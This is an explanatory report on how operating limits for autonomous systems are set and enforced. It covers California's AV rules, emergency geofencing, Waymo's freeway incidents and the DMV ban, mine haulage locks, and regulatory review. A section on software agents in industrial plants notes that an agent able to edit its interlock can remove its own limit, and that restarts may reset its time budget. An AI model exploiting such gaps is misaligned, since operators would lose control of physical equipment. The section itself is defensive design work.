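Refusing a trip is much easier than interrupting one because the vehicle is already parked. But a lock that runs only at departure can't respond if a street closes five minutes later, so the vehicle needs its own copy of the geofence and a way to receive changes. California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, the text of the state's 2026 rules on deploying autonomous vehicles, also requires a check in the vehicle, since the manufacturer must certify that its vehicles are designed to be incapable of driving autonomously outside their ODD.

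A geofence based on an old map can let a vehicle enter a street that has since closed. California requires manufacturers to keep their maps current with physical changes to the roads. Manufacturers also may not let customer-owned cars drive themselves on public roads until the available validated updates are installed. This prevents a car from using an outdated map when a newer one exists, but it can't help with a closure that the manufacturer hasn't yet mapped.

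Construction zones are especially hard to keep on a map because they can appear overnight. Three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, in one of the incidents that led to California's freeway ban of November 2026, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo had already recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June because the software failed to recognise ramp closures and construction zones. A fleet can enforce a freeway ban using the road types on its map, which rarely change, so the ban works even if the cars can't recognise a construction zone. But the fleet loses every freeway trip, including those on roads with no construction.

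A map can also be current but unsuitable for the vehicle. A detour that is fine for a car may take a driverless truck under a bridge that is too low. If a detour conflicts with a truck's size or weight limits, the California DMV requires the manufacturer to park the truck legally and check the route before it continues. Staff may not choose an alternative route using only commercial mapping programs that lack legal access information for that type of truck. They may use an alternative route only when safety requires the truck to keep moving, not to deliver the cargo on time.

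### Haulage zones in mines

A mine can enforce a much stricter geofence than a city can, because the mine's operator controls who enters. At a mine with driverless haul trucks, the operator separates an autonomous zone from the rest of the site with earth banks, gates and signs. Human-driven vehicles that enter the zone carry equipment that reports their position to the trucks' control system. That system assigns each truck a route and reserves a stretch of road ahead of it, which other driverless trucks may not enter until the first one has cleared it.

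The reservation also protects trucks that lose their radio link. Suppose a truck travels at 50 km/h, waits 3 seconds before treating the link as lost, and then brakes at 1.5 m/s². It covers 42 m before braking and 64 m while braking, or 106 m in total. If its reserved stretch always extends at least that far, plus a margin for error, the truck can stop without entering road reserved for another truck. A robotaxi lacks this protection because nobody can reserve 100 m of a public street for it.

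If a repair crew has to work on foot, the control room locks a section of the zone so that the system can't route trucks through it. The lock depends on whether people are present, because a fixed end time would be dangerous. If the crew expects to finish by 14:00 but a bolt sticks, a lock that expires at 14:00 would let the system send 300-tonne trucks towards them.

A single on-off setting can also fail when two crews are working in the same section. If the first crew reports that it has finished and the controller unlocks the section, the second crew loses its protection. It is safer to give each crew its own lock and reopen the section only after every crew has removed its lock and the control room has confirmed that the road is clear.

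The haul-road map goes out of date quickly because digging changes the roads. If an excavator has removed the outer 8 m of a road since the last survey, a truck can stay on its assigned path and still drive over the edge. The control system can compare map versions before it assigns a route, so that no truck uses an old one. Somebody still has to survey the change or lock the section before trucks return to it.

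### California's emergency geofencing rule

Since 1 July 2026, emergency officials in California have been able to order driverless vehicles out of an area by sending the operating company a message. The statute, reproduced by FindLaw, covers police officers, emergency dispatchers and other first responders. It defines an emergency as a sudden, unexpected occurrence that requires immediate action to protect life, health, property or essential public services. A planned event such as Fleet Week is unlikely to fit that definition.

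The procedure works as follows:

1. An official notifies the company that the official wishes to begin using the system. The company has 30 business days to provide all the information needed to send messages and to make sure it can receive them.
2. In an emergency, the official sends a message that identifies the area by street address, intersection, coordinates or another customary method. The message includes an initial duration, based on a reasonable assessment of the emergency.
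3. Within two minutes of receiving the message, the company directs its fleet to leave or avoid the area.
4. The restriction lasts for the initial duration, and the official may extend it where necessary.

The restriction starts when the official reports a condition and ends at a set time unless the official sends an extension.

The first step can take six weeks, so a fire department that waits until the day of a fire may not know where to send the message. The two minutes are also demanding for the company, because software or staff may have to turn a description such as "two blocks around Eighth and Mission" into a boundary on a map. If the boundary is a block too small, the cars can comply with it and still obstruct a fire engine.

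In the California DMV's account of the rule, vehicles already inside the area must leave, no others may enter, and violations can lead to permit restrictions or suspension. The company has two minutes after the message arrives to direct its cars, but neither the statute nor the regulation sets a time by which they must be gone. At 25 mph, a car covers about 1.3 km in two minutes, so one that is a kilometre away when the message arrives can enter the area before the company has to direct it elsewhere.

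The order also can't move a car that is stuck, as the Waymo cars with flat batteries were on 4 July 2026. To clear the area, an official would have to send the order before the exits jam.

#### From an official release to a fixed duration

The draft regulation that California DMV (2025) published in April would have prohibited operation in the area until the public agency that sent the message authorised travel to resume. Commenters objected that this went beyond the statute. California DMV accepted the objection in its *Final Statement of Reasons*, and under the adopted definition the restriction lasts for the duration that the official sets.

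Suppose a fire starts at 14:00 and the official closes the area for 90 minutes. If firefighters are still working there at 16:10 and nobody has extended the closure, cars may return at 15:30, while hoses are still lying across the street. Under the draft, the cars would have stayed out, but the area would have remained closed all night if the official had forgotten to release it.

The draft erred on the side of safety, while the adopted rule limits the loss of service. A company can reduce the risk of its cars returning too early by contacting the official ten minutes before the restriction expires. It can also keep its cars out longer, since the rule doesn't require them to go back.

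#### Vehicles out of contact

After the company receives a message, it still has to relay it to each car. The emergency can interfere with this, for example if a fire cuts power to the mobile network. The California DMV requires manufacturers of driverless vehicles to monitor the communication link continuously, with a redundant network, and to describe what the vehicle can do if the link deteriorates or fails.

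One solution is to give the car's list of closed areas a maximum age. Suppose the car requests a new list every 20 seconds. If the link fails, it has to park after 2 minutes without a new list, perhaps with a short allowance for leaving a junction. A shorter maximum age reduces the chance that the car drives into a closure missing from its list, but it also makes cars stop more often for ordinary gaps in coverage. With the 2-minute limit, a failure of the whole network would stop the whole fleet within 2 minutes. A company could allow more time in areas with few closures and poor reception.

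California's statute applies only to manufacturers whose vehicles operate without a human operator on board, which includes robotaxis carrying passengers. The DMV's matching certificate for deployed vehicles covers those under 10,001 pounds. The statute exempts heavier commercial vehicles from some duties, such as the two-way voice link, but not from the geofencing duty. Driverless trucks therefore also appear to be subject to the two-minute rule, even though their makers don't sign that certificate.

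### Time limits and interlocks for software agents

A software agent in a factory or waterworks acts by sending commands to pumps, valves and motors, so the operator limits it mainly by restricting which commands other equipment will accept. Operational technology is the engineering term for the computers and networks that control physical equipment.

Time limits restrict when or for how long an agent can send commands. An interlock allows an action only while the plant is in a given state.

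| Control | Example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Expiring credential | Access for 15 minutes | The effects of a command can outlast the credential |
| Maintenance window | Changes on Sundays from 02:00 to 04:00 | The plant may be in an unsafe state at 02:00 |
| Run-time budget | 20 minutes of work or 50 commands per task | The first command can cause the damage |
| Interlock | The drain valve opens only while the pump is stopped | A faulty sensor can report the wrong state |

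Time limits are useful against stolen credentials and software stuck in a loop. A stolen credential that lasts 15 minutes soon stops working, whereas a permanent password might work for years. An agent that repeats a failed command every 2 seconds would send 600 in 20 minutes, but a limit of 50 commands would stop it after about 100 seconds.

A credential that expires during a task can create a hazard. Suppose an agent has access until 02:15 and opens the inlet valve of a tank at 02:12. The tank has room for 10 m³ and fills at 2 m³ a minute, so it will overflow at 02:17. The agent plans to close the valve at 02:16, but by then it no longer has permission to send the command.

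The operator can prevent this in two ways. The command can include a duration, such as "open for 4 minutes", so that the local controller closes the valve without the agent. A level switch can also close the valve when 9 m³ has entered, at 02:16:30. The switch gives better protection because it works even if the flow is faster than expected or the agent sends the wrong duration. The operator should use both, since the switch might stick.

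An interlock that checks the plant only when an action starts is weaker than one that keeps checking. Suppose an agent may open a drain valve only while a pump is stopped. If someone tries to start the pump a minute later, the local controller has to block the pump or close the valve. The controller also has to be outside the agent's control, because an agent that can change the interlock's settings can remove its own limit.

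#### Clocks that disagree

Credentials and maintenance windows depend on the clock in the equipment that checks them. If that clock is 40 minutes slow, the equipment will accept a credential until 02:55 instead of 02:15. An ordinary quartz clock with an error of 20 parts per million drifts about 1.7 seconds a day, which adds up to 10.5 minutes in a year if the equipment never synchronises. A wrong time zone immediately causes an error of an hour or more.

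Software that enforces a run-time budget should measure elapsed time with a counter unaffected by changes to the system clock. Many such counters return to zero when the computer restarts. An agent with a 20-minute budget could then get another 20 minutes after every restart, unless the system stores the time already used somewhere the agent can't alter.

#### Government advice and working plants

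In December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and agencies in several other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The guidance calls for human oversight and fail-safe mechanisms and advises against leaving safety decisions to large language models. This advice supports putting the final check in a conventional interlock. For example, an agent could recommend a new pump speed, and a separate controller would reject any speed outside the safe range.

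Google has used a similar division of work to cool its data centres. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (2018), by Google and its AI company DeepMind, describes a system that reads thousands of sensors every five minutes and selects settings that should save energy. The system checks its choice against the operators' safety constraints, and the data centre's local controls check it again before applying it. Operators can switch from AI control back to conventional rules at any time.

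The Japanese engineering company Yokogawa reported in 2022 that its AI had controlled part of a working chemical plant for 35 days. This deployment is evidence that learned software can operate industrial equipment when engineers have defined its task closely. It is weaker evidence that an agent based on a language model could do so, because such an agent may compose its own sequence of commands across several systems. Engineers can't list every bad sequence in advance, so interlocks on the physical equipment become more important.

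### Overrides left on

People sometimes need to bypass a limit, for example to test a sensor or move a stalled car. California requires any override system in a driverless car to let police officers and firefighters immobilise or move the car in an emergency, and the manufacturer has to train them to use it. If a firefighter moves the car and leaves the override on, the car may stay where it is and block the next vehicle. Remote staff therefore need an alert that the override is still active.

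A forgotten bypass can be more dangerous in a plant because everything may seem to work normally. Suppose the tank's level switch fails 1 in 1,000 times that it is needed. If technicians bypass it for a test and forget to restore it for one day a year, there is also a 1 in 365 chance that the switch will be disabled when an emergency occurs at a random time. This nearly quadruples the chance of failure, from 0.1% to about 0.37%.

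An expiry time on the bypass limits this exposure. If the technician needs an hour, the controller can sound an alarm after 50 minutes and restore the interlock after 60, unless a supervisor approves an extension. Restoring the interlock must never start the machine, because the technician may still be working on it. The machine should stay off until the technician removes a physical lock from its power supply and somebody deliberately restarts it.

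## How regulators approve, enforce and restrict operating limits

Regulators seldom see an interlock or a dispatch lock at work. They approve an operating envelope based mostly on the manufacturer's written account, then rely on company reports, police officers and bystanders to learn whether the vehicles stay inside it. California adopted detailed rules for both approval and monitoring in April 2026, and by November the state had taken Waymo's driverless cars off its freeways.

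### What a manufacturer has to declare

A company that wants to deploy autonomous vehicles in California applies to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). Section 228.08 of California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires the company to:

- identify the ODD and certify that the vehicles are "designed to be incapable" of driving autonomously outside it;
- list the restricted conditions in which the vehicles can't drive themselves, or can't do so reliably, including weather, traffic and types of road;
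- explain how the system identifies weather bad enough to require a minimal risk condition;
- describe what a vehicle does when it leaves the ODD or meets a restricted condition;
- certify that it has given the local authorities written notice of the ODD, every public road the vehicles will use, the starting date, and the days and times of operation.

Somebody at the company signs the plans and reports under penalty of perjury.

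This declaration gives exact hours but can leave the weather limits imprecise. A company has to explain how its system identifies bad weather, but the regulation sets no numerical threshold for rain or visibility and no method for measuring them. Two companies could therefore both exclude "heavy rain" and stop their cars at quite different rates of rainfall.

The certificate that vehicles are "designed to be incapable" of leaving the ODD also provides more assurance for some limits than for others. A dispatch lock can enforce closing times and forbidden roads, but the software has to detect fog before it can enforce a fog limit. A car that fails to detect the fog will keep driving, and the certificate may still be true because it covers the design, not every outcome.

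The application also needs a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe. It has to cover component failures, the system's performance limits, its artificial intelligence, cybersecurity and daily operations. The DMV may consult outside experts on the safety case. It approves the application if the documents are complete and the company has tested the system enough to satisfy the DMV that it poses no unreasonable risk. The regulation doesn't require the DMV to test a vehicle itself.

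A DMV permit has no expiry date, unlike Cruise's passenger permit from the CPUC. It stays valid until the company gives it up or the department notices a problem and suspends or revokes it.

### How California can narrow a permit

The DMV doesn't have to choose between tolerating a problem and withdrawing the whole permit. Under section 228.22 it can impose an operational restriction, which may:

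- reduce the number of vehicles in an area;
- remove places, types of road or weather conditions from the ODD;
- shorten the hours of operation;
- require a test driver or support worker in the vehicle.

These measures are not interchangeable. A smaller fleet doesn't make individual cars safer, as San Francisco's November flood showed, and a weather restriction only works if the cars or their dispatchers recognise the weather.

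California DMV provides an ordinary procedure and an immediate one.

| | With notice | Immediate |
|---|---|---|
| Typical grounds | Breaking the rules, submitting misleading information, failing to answer the department, unreasonable risk | Imminent hazard, misrepresenting safety information, an open federal recall of the driving system |
| Start | After 30 days' written notice | At once |
| Time to request a hearing | 10 days, for a hearing before the order takes effect | 5 days |
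| Effect of the request | The order waits if there is no decision by its starting date | The order stays in force, and the hearing must take place within 21 days |

If a company receives an ordinary notice on 1 March, it has until 11 March to request an early hearing, and the restriction can start on 31 March. A 30-day wait is reasonable in a dispute about missing reports but would be far too long if cars were driving towards road crews, so the DMV can skip it when it finds an imminent hazard.

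The deployment article adopts the definitions in a separate article on testing but doesn't itself define an imminent hazard. The director of the DMV conducts the hearing or appoints an officer from the department's staff to conduct it, so the department reviews its own order at this stage.

To get a restriction lifted, the company submits data describing how it has addressed the deficiencies that led to it. The department must lift the restriction once it is satisfied, so the end depends on evidence rather than a set date. The article sets no standard of proof, so a company can't know in advance how much data will be enough. It also sets no deadline for the department's decision and doesn't specify whether the department must test the fix.

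### Waymo on the freeways

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) contains the company's account of incidents in Phoenix the following spring. In one incident on 11 April and five on 19 April, cars drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones that road authorities had planned in advance. Waymo restricted its freeway driving until it had improved how it tracked and responded to closures.

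On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes under construction. Elliot Slade, a passenger in one incident that month, told CBS News that there were construction signs and lights, with police in the distance, and that the car sped up. The police chased it until it left the highway and pulled over in a residential neighbourhood.

Waymo restricted freeway driving again on 19 May, and on 8 June it decided to recall all 3,871 vehicles that could drive on freeways without a driver. It told NHTSA that the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, had put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. By 29 June every driverless vehicle had new software that recognised construction zones better, gave them higher priority and slowed the car when it detected a possible one.

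Waymo told NHTSA that it began to resume freeway operations on 25 June, but *California bans Waymo robotaxis from its freeways over construction zones* (Popa, 2026) dates the return of freeway rides to late July. Both dates could be right if Waymo drove without public passengers for the first month. In September the company extended freeway rides to Austin.

On 5 November three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, a Waymo car tried to pass California Highway Patrol vehicles that were deliberately holding back traffic. It drove briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked that too (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Video of the attempt spread widely on social media (Associated Press, 2026).

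On 6 November, Waymo changed its approved operating scope to reduce its cars' exposure to closed freeway lanes. Three days later, three of its cars drove into lanes coned off for construction, according to Boursorama's *Waymo explique que ce rappel fait suite à 11 nouveaux incidents*, a French version of a Reuters report.

The DMV's order, issued on 11 November and announced on the 17th, bars Waymo from carrying passengers or testing without a driver on any freeway in the state. The department said that "recurring incursions" into active construction zones posed an imminent hazard to workers, vehicles and equipment. It added that the incursions had continued despite "a prior restriction" and corrective actions after 18 May. Waymo had told NHTSA that its own safety committee restricted freeway driving in May, so the earlier restriction may have been voluntary.

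Waymo replied that the recent encounters on US 101 had caused no injuries or collisions. It also stopped freeway rides in its other markets to evaluate its performance, and said it was working with the DMV to resume them. Its cars still carry passengers on surface streets, with more than half a million trips a week across the country. Waymo told CBS News that it would keep testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

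The order has not led to a quick return. Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Each appears to cover its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One concerns officers who direct traffic by hand at junctions, and Waymo had already finished a software update for this on 6 November. The other concerns closed freeway lanes. Rivers reports eight such incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, all without collisions or injuries. As of 30 November, Waymo had no final remedy for closed lanes and was keeping its cars off freeways.

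#### How much the repeated incidents prove

Three narrower measures had failed to solve the problem by the time of the order. The first, the April changes, is the weakest evidence against Waymo because those changes dealt with closed ramps in Phoenix, while the cars in May drove between cones. The June software directly targeted construction zones, but the fleet still entered closed lanes at least eight times that autumn. The reduced scope of 6 November failed within three days.

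Eight incidents in 37 days is about one every four and a half days. If incidents were independent and continued at that rate, the chance of three or more from 7 to 9 November would be about 3%. But they probably aren't independent, because several cars can follow the same route into the same closure, as three did near Burlingame. The three entries on 9 November might reflect one missed closure. The smaller scope didn't keep the cars out, but these figures can't show that it made matters worse.

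Regulators also have some reason to be wary of the next fix. The Straits Times reports that NHTSA is examining whether a Waymo update from late 2025 failed to stop its cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights. Most of those violations happened after Waymo said the update was in place.

### Why the DMV removed a type of road

The DMV was concerned about construction zones and police activity, but it banned the cars from freeways. A narrower ban on driving in closed freeway lanes would have changed nothing, because that was already illegal and the cars were supposed to avoid it. To obey such a ban, a car has to recognise the closure, which the software had failed to do.

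A freeway ban avoids the problem because a car can obey it using only its map. Anyone who sees an empty driver's seat on Interstate 280 can also tell that something is wrong. Road type is a crude proxy for construction, but the cars, the company and the police can all check it.

Narrower restrictions were possible, and each would have left a gap.

| Restriction | What it would have missed |
|---|---|
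| No freeway driving at night, when crews do much of their work | Daytime work, crashes and police traffic breaks |
| No driving on stretches with a published closure | Closures that start early, move or never reach the map |
| A lower top speed | Entries into closed lanes, and the danger of a slow car among fast traffic |
| A test driver in every car | Little, if the driver stays alert, but the service would no longer be driverless |

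The second row is close to what Waymo had been trying. Its June changes included better identification of construction zones planned in advance. A published schedule of closures is also a time-based limit, and like other such limits, it may not match conditions on the road. It doesn't include police traffic breaks, and if a crew sets out its cones at 8:40 p.m. for a closure listed from 9, a car that relies on the schedule could drive into them during those 20 minutes.

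The ban prevents Waymo from running many safe trips. Suppose, for illustration, that one freeway trip in 500 meets a closed lane and that the cars recognise 95% of closures. One trip in 10,000 then enters a closed lane, so the ban removes 10,000 freeway trips for every incursion it prevents. The ban is still reasonable because a car that enters a closed lane may hit someone working there. At 65 mph (29 m/s), with a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and braking at 4 m/s², a car needs about 120 m to stop, and a worker on foot behind a line of cones doesn't expect traffic from that side.

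The ban also moves some of the risk to city streets, where passengers who would have taken the freeway now make longer trips and the cars meet far more pedestrians and cyclists. Whether it reduces injuries overall depends on how well the cars handle those streets. The overall crash rate of Waymo's cars per million miles is falling, according to an analysis of federal data in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*. But a falling average can hide a serious weakness in handling closed lanes, because they make up so few of the miles.

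The DMV could have gone further, because state rules let it immediately suspend a permit for vehicles under an open federal recall of their driving system. Waymo's entire fleet appears to have been under such a recall since 19 November. But the known defect concerned freeways, so stopping every car would have been hard to justify, and a restriction on one type of road fits the evidence much better.

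The order also limits how Waymo can gather the evidence it needs to resume driverless freeway service. According to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026), the company has to provide evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations within their ODD. It can't collect that evidence in driverless cars on Californian freeways, but it can use test tracks, simulation, or freeway drives with a specialist at the wheel. A specialist who takes over early will prevent the mistakes the test is supposed to reveal, so Waymo then has to estimate what the car would have done next, usually by replaying the scene in simulation.

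### Road vehicles, drones and ships under other regulators

In most fields the manufacturer or operator proposes the operating limits, as in California. Fields differ mainly in who checks those limits and how far the reviewer relies on the applicant's own documents.

#### The UN regulation on automated driving

Governments agree many of their technical rules for vehicles in a forum hosted by the United Nations. In January 2026, the forum's working party on automated vehicles agreed a draft regulation covering automated driving systems generally and sent it to the forum for a vote planned for June. The older Regulation No. 157, on lane-keeping cars, sets important limits itself, such as the top speed and the ten seconds a driver has to take over. Under the draft, the manufacturer instead defines the operational design domain (ODD) and supports it with a safety case.

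In countries that approve vehicles before sale, a government authority or a technical service working for it then audits the safety case and the company's safety management, and tests the vehicle. The authority can, for example, put cones on a test track and see what the car does. But a track test covers only a few arrangements of cones, and Waymo's cars had presumably passed many such tests before they encountered the closures in Phoenix and Burlingame. The manufacturer also has to monitor its vehicles in service and report what it finds.

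The US federal government gives no such approval for ordinary vehicles. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the federal standards, and NHTSA acts later through investigations and recalls. That leaves states such as California to decide where and when a driverless car may operate.

#### US drones beyond visual line of sight

The pilot of a small drone in the US normally has to keep it in sight. A company that wants to fly farther has had to ask the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for permission, usually a waiver. The company proposes the flight area and the safeguards, and the FAA decides whether they are adequate and adds conditions.

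In August 2025 the FAA proposed standing rules to replace much of this case-by-case work. The operator would define the boundaries of its flight area and the approximate number of daily flights, and the FAA would approve the area. The drone's manufacturer would declare that the aircraft meets FAA-accepted technical standards.

Distance makes weather limits harder to check. The ordinary rules for small drones require visibility of at least 3 miles, as observed from the control station. This works when the pilot is near the drone, but a pilot 10 miles away may be in sunshine while the drone is in fog. The operator then needs weather measurements from along the route.

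The FAA's rule for night flights is easier to verify from the ground because an inspector can see the drone's light. Until 2021, the pilot of a small drone needed a waiver to fly at night. Since then, the pilot has needed night training and the drone has needed a light visible for 3 miles. The change replaced a limit based on daylight with training and equipment requirements.

#### Autonomous ships

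The IMO's 2026 code for autonomous ships is non-mandatory, so it applies where a flag state, the country where a ship is registered, chooses to use it. The shipowner and designers describe the operational envelope, and the flag state decides whether to accept it. Flag states often delegate the technical work to a classification society, an organisation that surveys ships and certifies their construction. The IMO plans a mandatory version of the code in 2032.

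Port inspectors provide a second check when a ship calls abroad. They can examine its certificates, test an alarm and ask to see the recorded limits on wind and waves. While the ship is tied up, they can't test how it would handle a night passage with small boats crossing ahead, so they rely on the flag state's assessment and the ship's records.

### What an inspector can check from outside

Someone standing at the roadside can verify a clock limit much more completely than a sensed one.

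| Limit | What an outsider can see | What only the company's records show |
|---|---|---|
| No service after 6 a.m. | A car on the road at 6:10 | Whether it was carrying a passenger or returning empty |
| No freeways | A car on a freeway | Whether a person was driving it remotely |
| No service during a flood alert | The published alert and the car | When the company received the alert and told its cars |
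| No driving when visibility is below 165 m | Roughly how thick the fog is | The sensor's reading and the time of the response |
| No new trips when requests for help double | Cars standing still | The number of requests |

Enforcing a fixed schedule can require more evidence than the time. Since July 2026, a Californian police officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law can issue a notice of noncompliance, which records the time, place and licence plate. The officer also has to confirm that the autonomous technology was switched on. A light inside the cabin shows this, but an officer may not be able to see it as the car drives past. The manufacturer must forward the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer asks for a priority review.

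However, these notices concern traffic law, and a car can break an operating limit without breaking a traffic law. For example, ordinary traffic rules don't forbid driving in moderate rain. To tell whether a robotaxi in a downpour had broken its rain limit, an officer would need to know the limit, measure the rain at that spot and find out what the car had measured.

Tying the limit to a public measurement makes the officer's job easier but the limit less precise. If service must stop whenever a National Weather Service flash flood warning is in force for the city, cars will also stop in districts that stay dry, and a flood can come before the warning, as it did in Atlanta.

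In the freeway case, police and bystanders saw the attempt to pass the highway patrol on Interstate 280, which could be recognised as a failure without sensor data. But the DMV publicly cited only two November incidents when it announced its order. A week later, it emerged that Waymo had told NHTSA of 11 closed-lane entries since 1 October. Without the company's records, the public would probably have learned of few of the others.

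### Which records close the gap

California requires several kinds of record, but they are more useful for studying crashes than for checking operating limits. The California DMV requires a recorder that stores sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision, and the manufacturer must keep that data for three years in a form that nobody can edit. None of the 11 closed-lane entries ended in a collision, so this rule didn't require Waymo to save any data from them.

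A 30-second recording can also be too short. The driverless bus in the earlier fog example takes 45 seconds to stop after visibility crosses its trigger threshold. If it hits something just before it stops, the recording begins about 15 seconds after visibility crossed the threshold. An investigator could see the fog and the braking, but not whether the bus had reacted to the threshold on time.

Companies also send the DMV quarterly reports that give the miles each vehicle drove autonomously and list each time a driverless vehicle became immobilised. The mileage totals don't separate night from day or rain from dry weather. If one company's cars get stuck in rain 10 times and another's 20 times, the department can't tell from the totals which company has the higher rate per mile of rain driving, because the second may have driven three times as far in the rain.

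The department may also send a company a formal notice requesting details of an incident. Operation outside a known ODD constraint is one of the listed reasons for sending one. The request can cover every incident of the same type, the software version and any video. A company that fails to answer risks a restriction on its permit. The request only helps if someone has already noticed a problem and the company kept the data.

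A log designed for operating limits would record, at regular intervals:

- the time, from a synchronised clock, and the vehicle's position;
- each sensor reading that a limit depends on, including missing readings;
- the threshold in force and the version of the map and software;
- whether the limit had been crossed, and what the vehicle did;
- whether the automated system, a remote worker or a person on board was in control.

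The log has to include the times when the bus did not stop. If it contains only stops for fog, an auditor can find needless stops but not the foggy mornings when the bus should have stopped and didn't.

Such a log is small because it holds numbers rather than video. At 200 bytes a second, a vehicle produces about 17 megabytes a day, and Waymo's 4,488 vehicles together about 78 gigabytes, which fits on a memory card. The log also raises fewer privacy concerns than camera images of everyone on the pavement, but its position data still reveals where passengers went, so the regulator would need rules on who may see that data.

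Nobody has to read it all. Suppose a company breaks its fog limit in 2% of foggy hours. An inspector who picks 100 of those hours at random and requests the logs has a chance of

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ = 87%

of finding at least one breach, if the logs are accurate. The inspector has to choose the hours, preferably from public weather records. If the company chooses them, the sample can be spotless and prove nothing.

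The company might also alter a record after an incident. A hash chain makes this detectable. A hash function turns any data into a short code that changes completely if the data change. For each record rᵢ, the software calculates

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, rᵢ)

so every code depends on the record and on all the records before it. The company sends the last code of the day to the regulator. If someone later changes the visibility at 7:12 a.m. from 140 m to 170 m, every subsequent code changes, and the last one no longer matches the regulator's copy. The chain offers no protection against a false value that the software wrote in the first place.

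The inspector needs an independent measurement to catch false readings. Suppose the driverless bus regularly passes a roadside visibility sensor, and each instrument has random errors with a standard deviation of 10 m. The difference between the two readings then has a standard deviation of about 14 m. If the bus reports 180 m and the roadside sensor 155 m, the bus may have broken its limit of 165 m, but this one comparison is poor evidence of a breach because a gap of 25 m or more would occur by chance about 8% of the time. Over 100 independent passes, the uncertainty in the average difference falls to 1.4 m, so the inspector could reliably detect a bus whose readings are as little as 5 m too high on average.

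## Reviewing limits and deciding when to widen them

If roadside checks show that a bus's fog sensor reads 5 m too high, the operator has to correct the sensor or raise the trigger threshold. Limits also need review when nothing has gone wrong, because the evidence behind them goes out of date. A limit set for an unproven system may restrict it more than is justified once the system has a good record.

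### Reviews by date and reviews by event

Like an operating limit, a review can follow the calendar or a condition. Because California's deployment permits don't expire, the DMV has no fixed occasion to reconsider one. California DMV can instead take a fresh look when:

- the company asks to change its operating conditions;
- an incident, a police notice or a credible public report raises a concern;
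- the company's quarterly reports show a problem, such as more stalled vehicles;
- the company reports a safety defect to NHTSA, with a copy to the DMV on the same day.

Driverless testing permits come up for renewal, at a fee of $3,600, according to California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons*. The CPUC set a stricter time limit on an exemption that let Cruise use its parent company's cars in its driverless pilot. The exemption lasted 12 months and Cruise could renew it only once, so it ended on 2 June 2023 regardless of how well the arrangement had worked. The CPUC gave Cruise's paid service a separate exemption without that cut-off.

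Reviews triggered by events can miss slow changes. If the fog sensor's error grows by 1 m a month, it will use up the 20 m margin for sensor error in 20 months, without any incident to trigger a review. A yearly comparison with a roadside sensor would reveal the first 12 m of error before the margin ran out. But with yearly reviews alone, a fault that appears at a random point in the year would go unreviewed for six months on average. An operator therefore needs both kinds of review. The yearly one should include new measurements, because filling in a form about whether anything has changed won't reveal the drift.

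### Which changes need approval in California

Under section 228.12, a manufacturer has to file an amended application, and wait for approval, before it deploys vehicles with any of these changes:

- a different SAE level of automation;
- a new type of road;
- a top speed more than 15 mph above the approved one;
- a new geographic area;
- the removal of a restricted condition, such as a ban on driving in heavy rain;
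- a new make or model of vehicle;
- different days or hours of operation.

Adding a restricted condition isn't on the list of changes that need approval. A company can therefore tighten its weather limits at once but needs approval to loosen them, which is sensible when the evidence is uncertain.

Software updates and new sensors aren't on the list either, unless they come with a new model or another listed change. This is a weakness, because an update can make a car worse at detecting pedestrians in rain. The DMV can suspend a permit immediately if a company deploys undisclosed autonomous functions, but a worse version of a disclosed function may not count as undisclosed.

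An amendment needs an updated safety case and a minimum number of autonomous test miles on public roads.

| Vehicle | First permit | Amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Most light vehicles | 50,000 miles | 25,000 miles |
| Low-speed vehicles | 10,000 miles | 10,000 miles |
| Heavy trucks | 1,000,000 miles | 250,000 miles |

In *California's long wait for autonomous trucks may soon end*, FreightWaves calculated from the draft rules that a truck's first permit requires a million miles, 500,000 with a test driver and 500,000 without one. For an amendment, up to 200,000 of the 250,000 miles can come from other states, but 50,000 must be driverless miles in California within the intended ODD.

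Companies collect these miles under a testing permit. The miles must extend "throughout the intended operational design domain", but the regulation sets no minimum mileage in the conditions the company wants to add. A company could ask to drive in heavy rain after 25,000 test miles, only a few hundred of them in rain. The DMV could then request more information, but it doesn't have to.

### How much 25,000 miles can show

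Suppose a vehicle has a dangerous event, such as failing to yield to a pedestrian, with probability p on each mile, and that the miles are independent. The chance of no events in n miles is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

With no events in 25,000 miles, the bound is 3/25,000, or 1.2 events per 10,000 miles. The vehicle may be much safer than that, but the test can't rule out one event every 8,300 miles.

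If 2% of the test miles were in heavy rain, only 500 miles are direct evidence about rain. The bound for rain is then 3/500, or 6 events per 1,000 miles. To lower it to 1.2 per 10,000, the company needs 25,000 miles in heavy rain, or 1.25 million test miles in total if the share of heavy rain stays at 2%.

| Test miles without an event | Of which in heavy rain | Bound for all conditions | Bound for heavy rain |
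|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | 500 | 1.2 per 10,000 | 6 per 1,000 |
| 250,000 | 5,000 | 1.2 per 100,000 | 6 per 10,000 |
| 1,250,000 | 25,000 | 2.4 per million | 1.2 per 10,000 |

If the company sends its test cars out when rain is forecast, so that a fifth of its miles are in heavy rain, it needs 125,000 miles instead of 1.25 million. Choosing when to test also helps with a change of hours. If the company spreads 25,000 miles evenly over the day, four rush hours receive about 4,200 of them, and the bound for those hours is 7.2 per 10,000.

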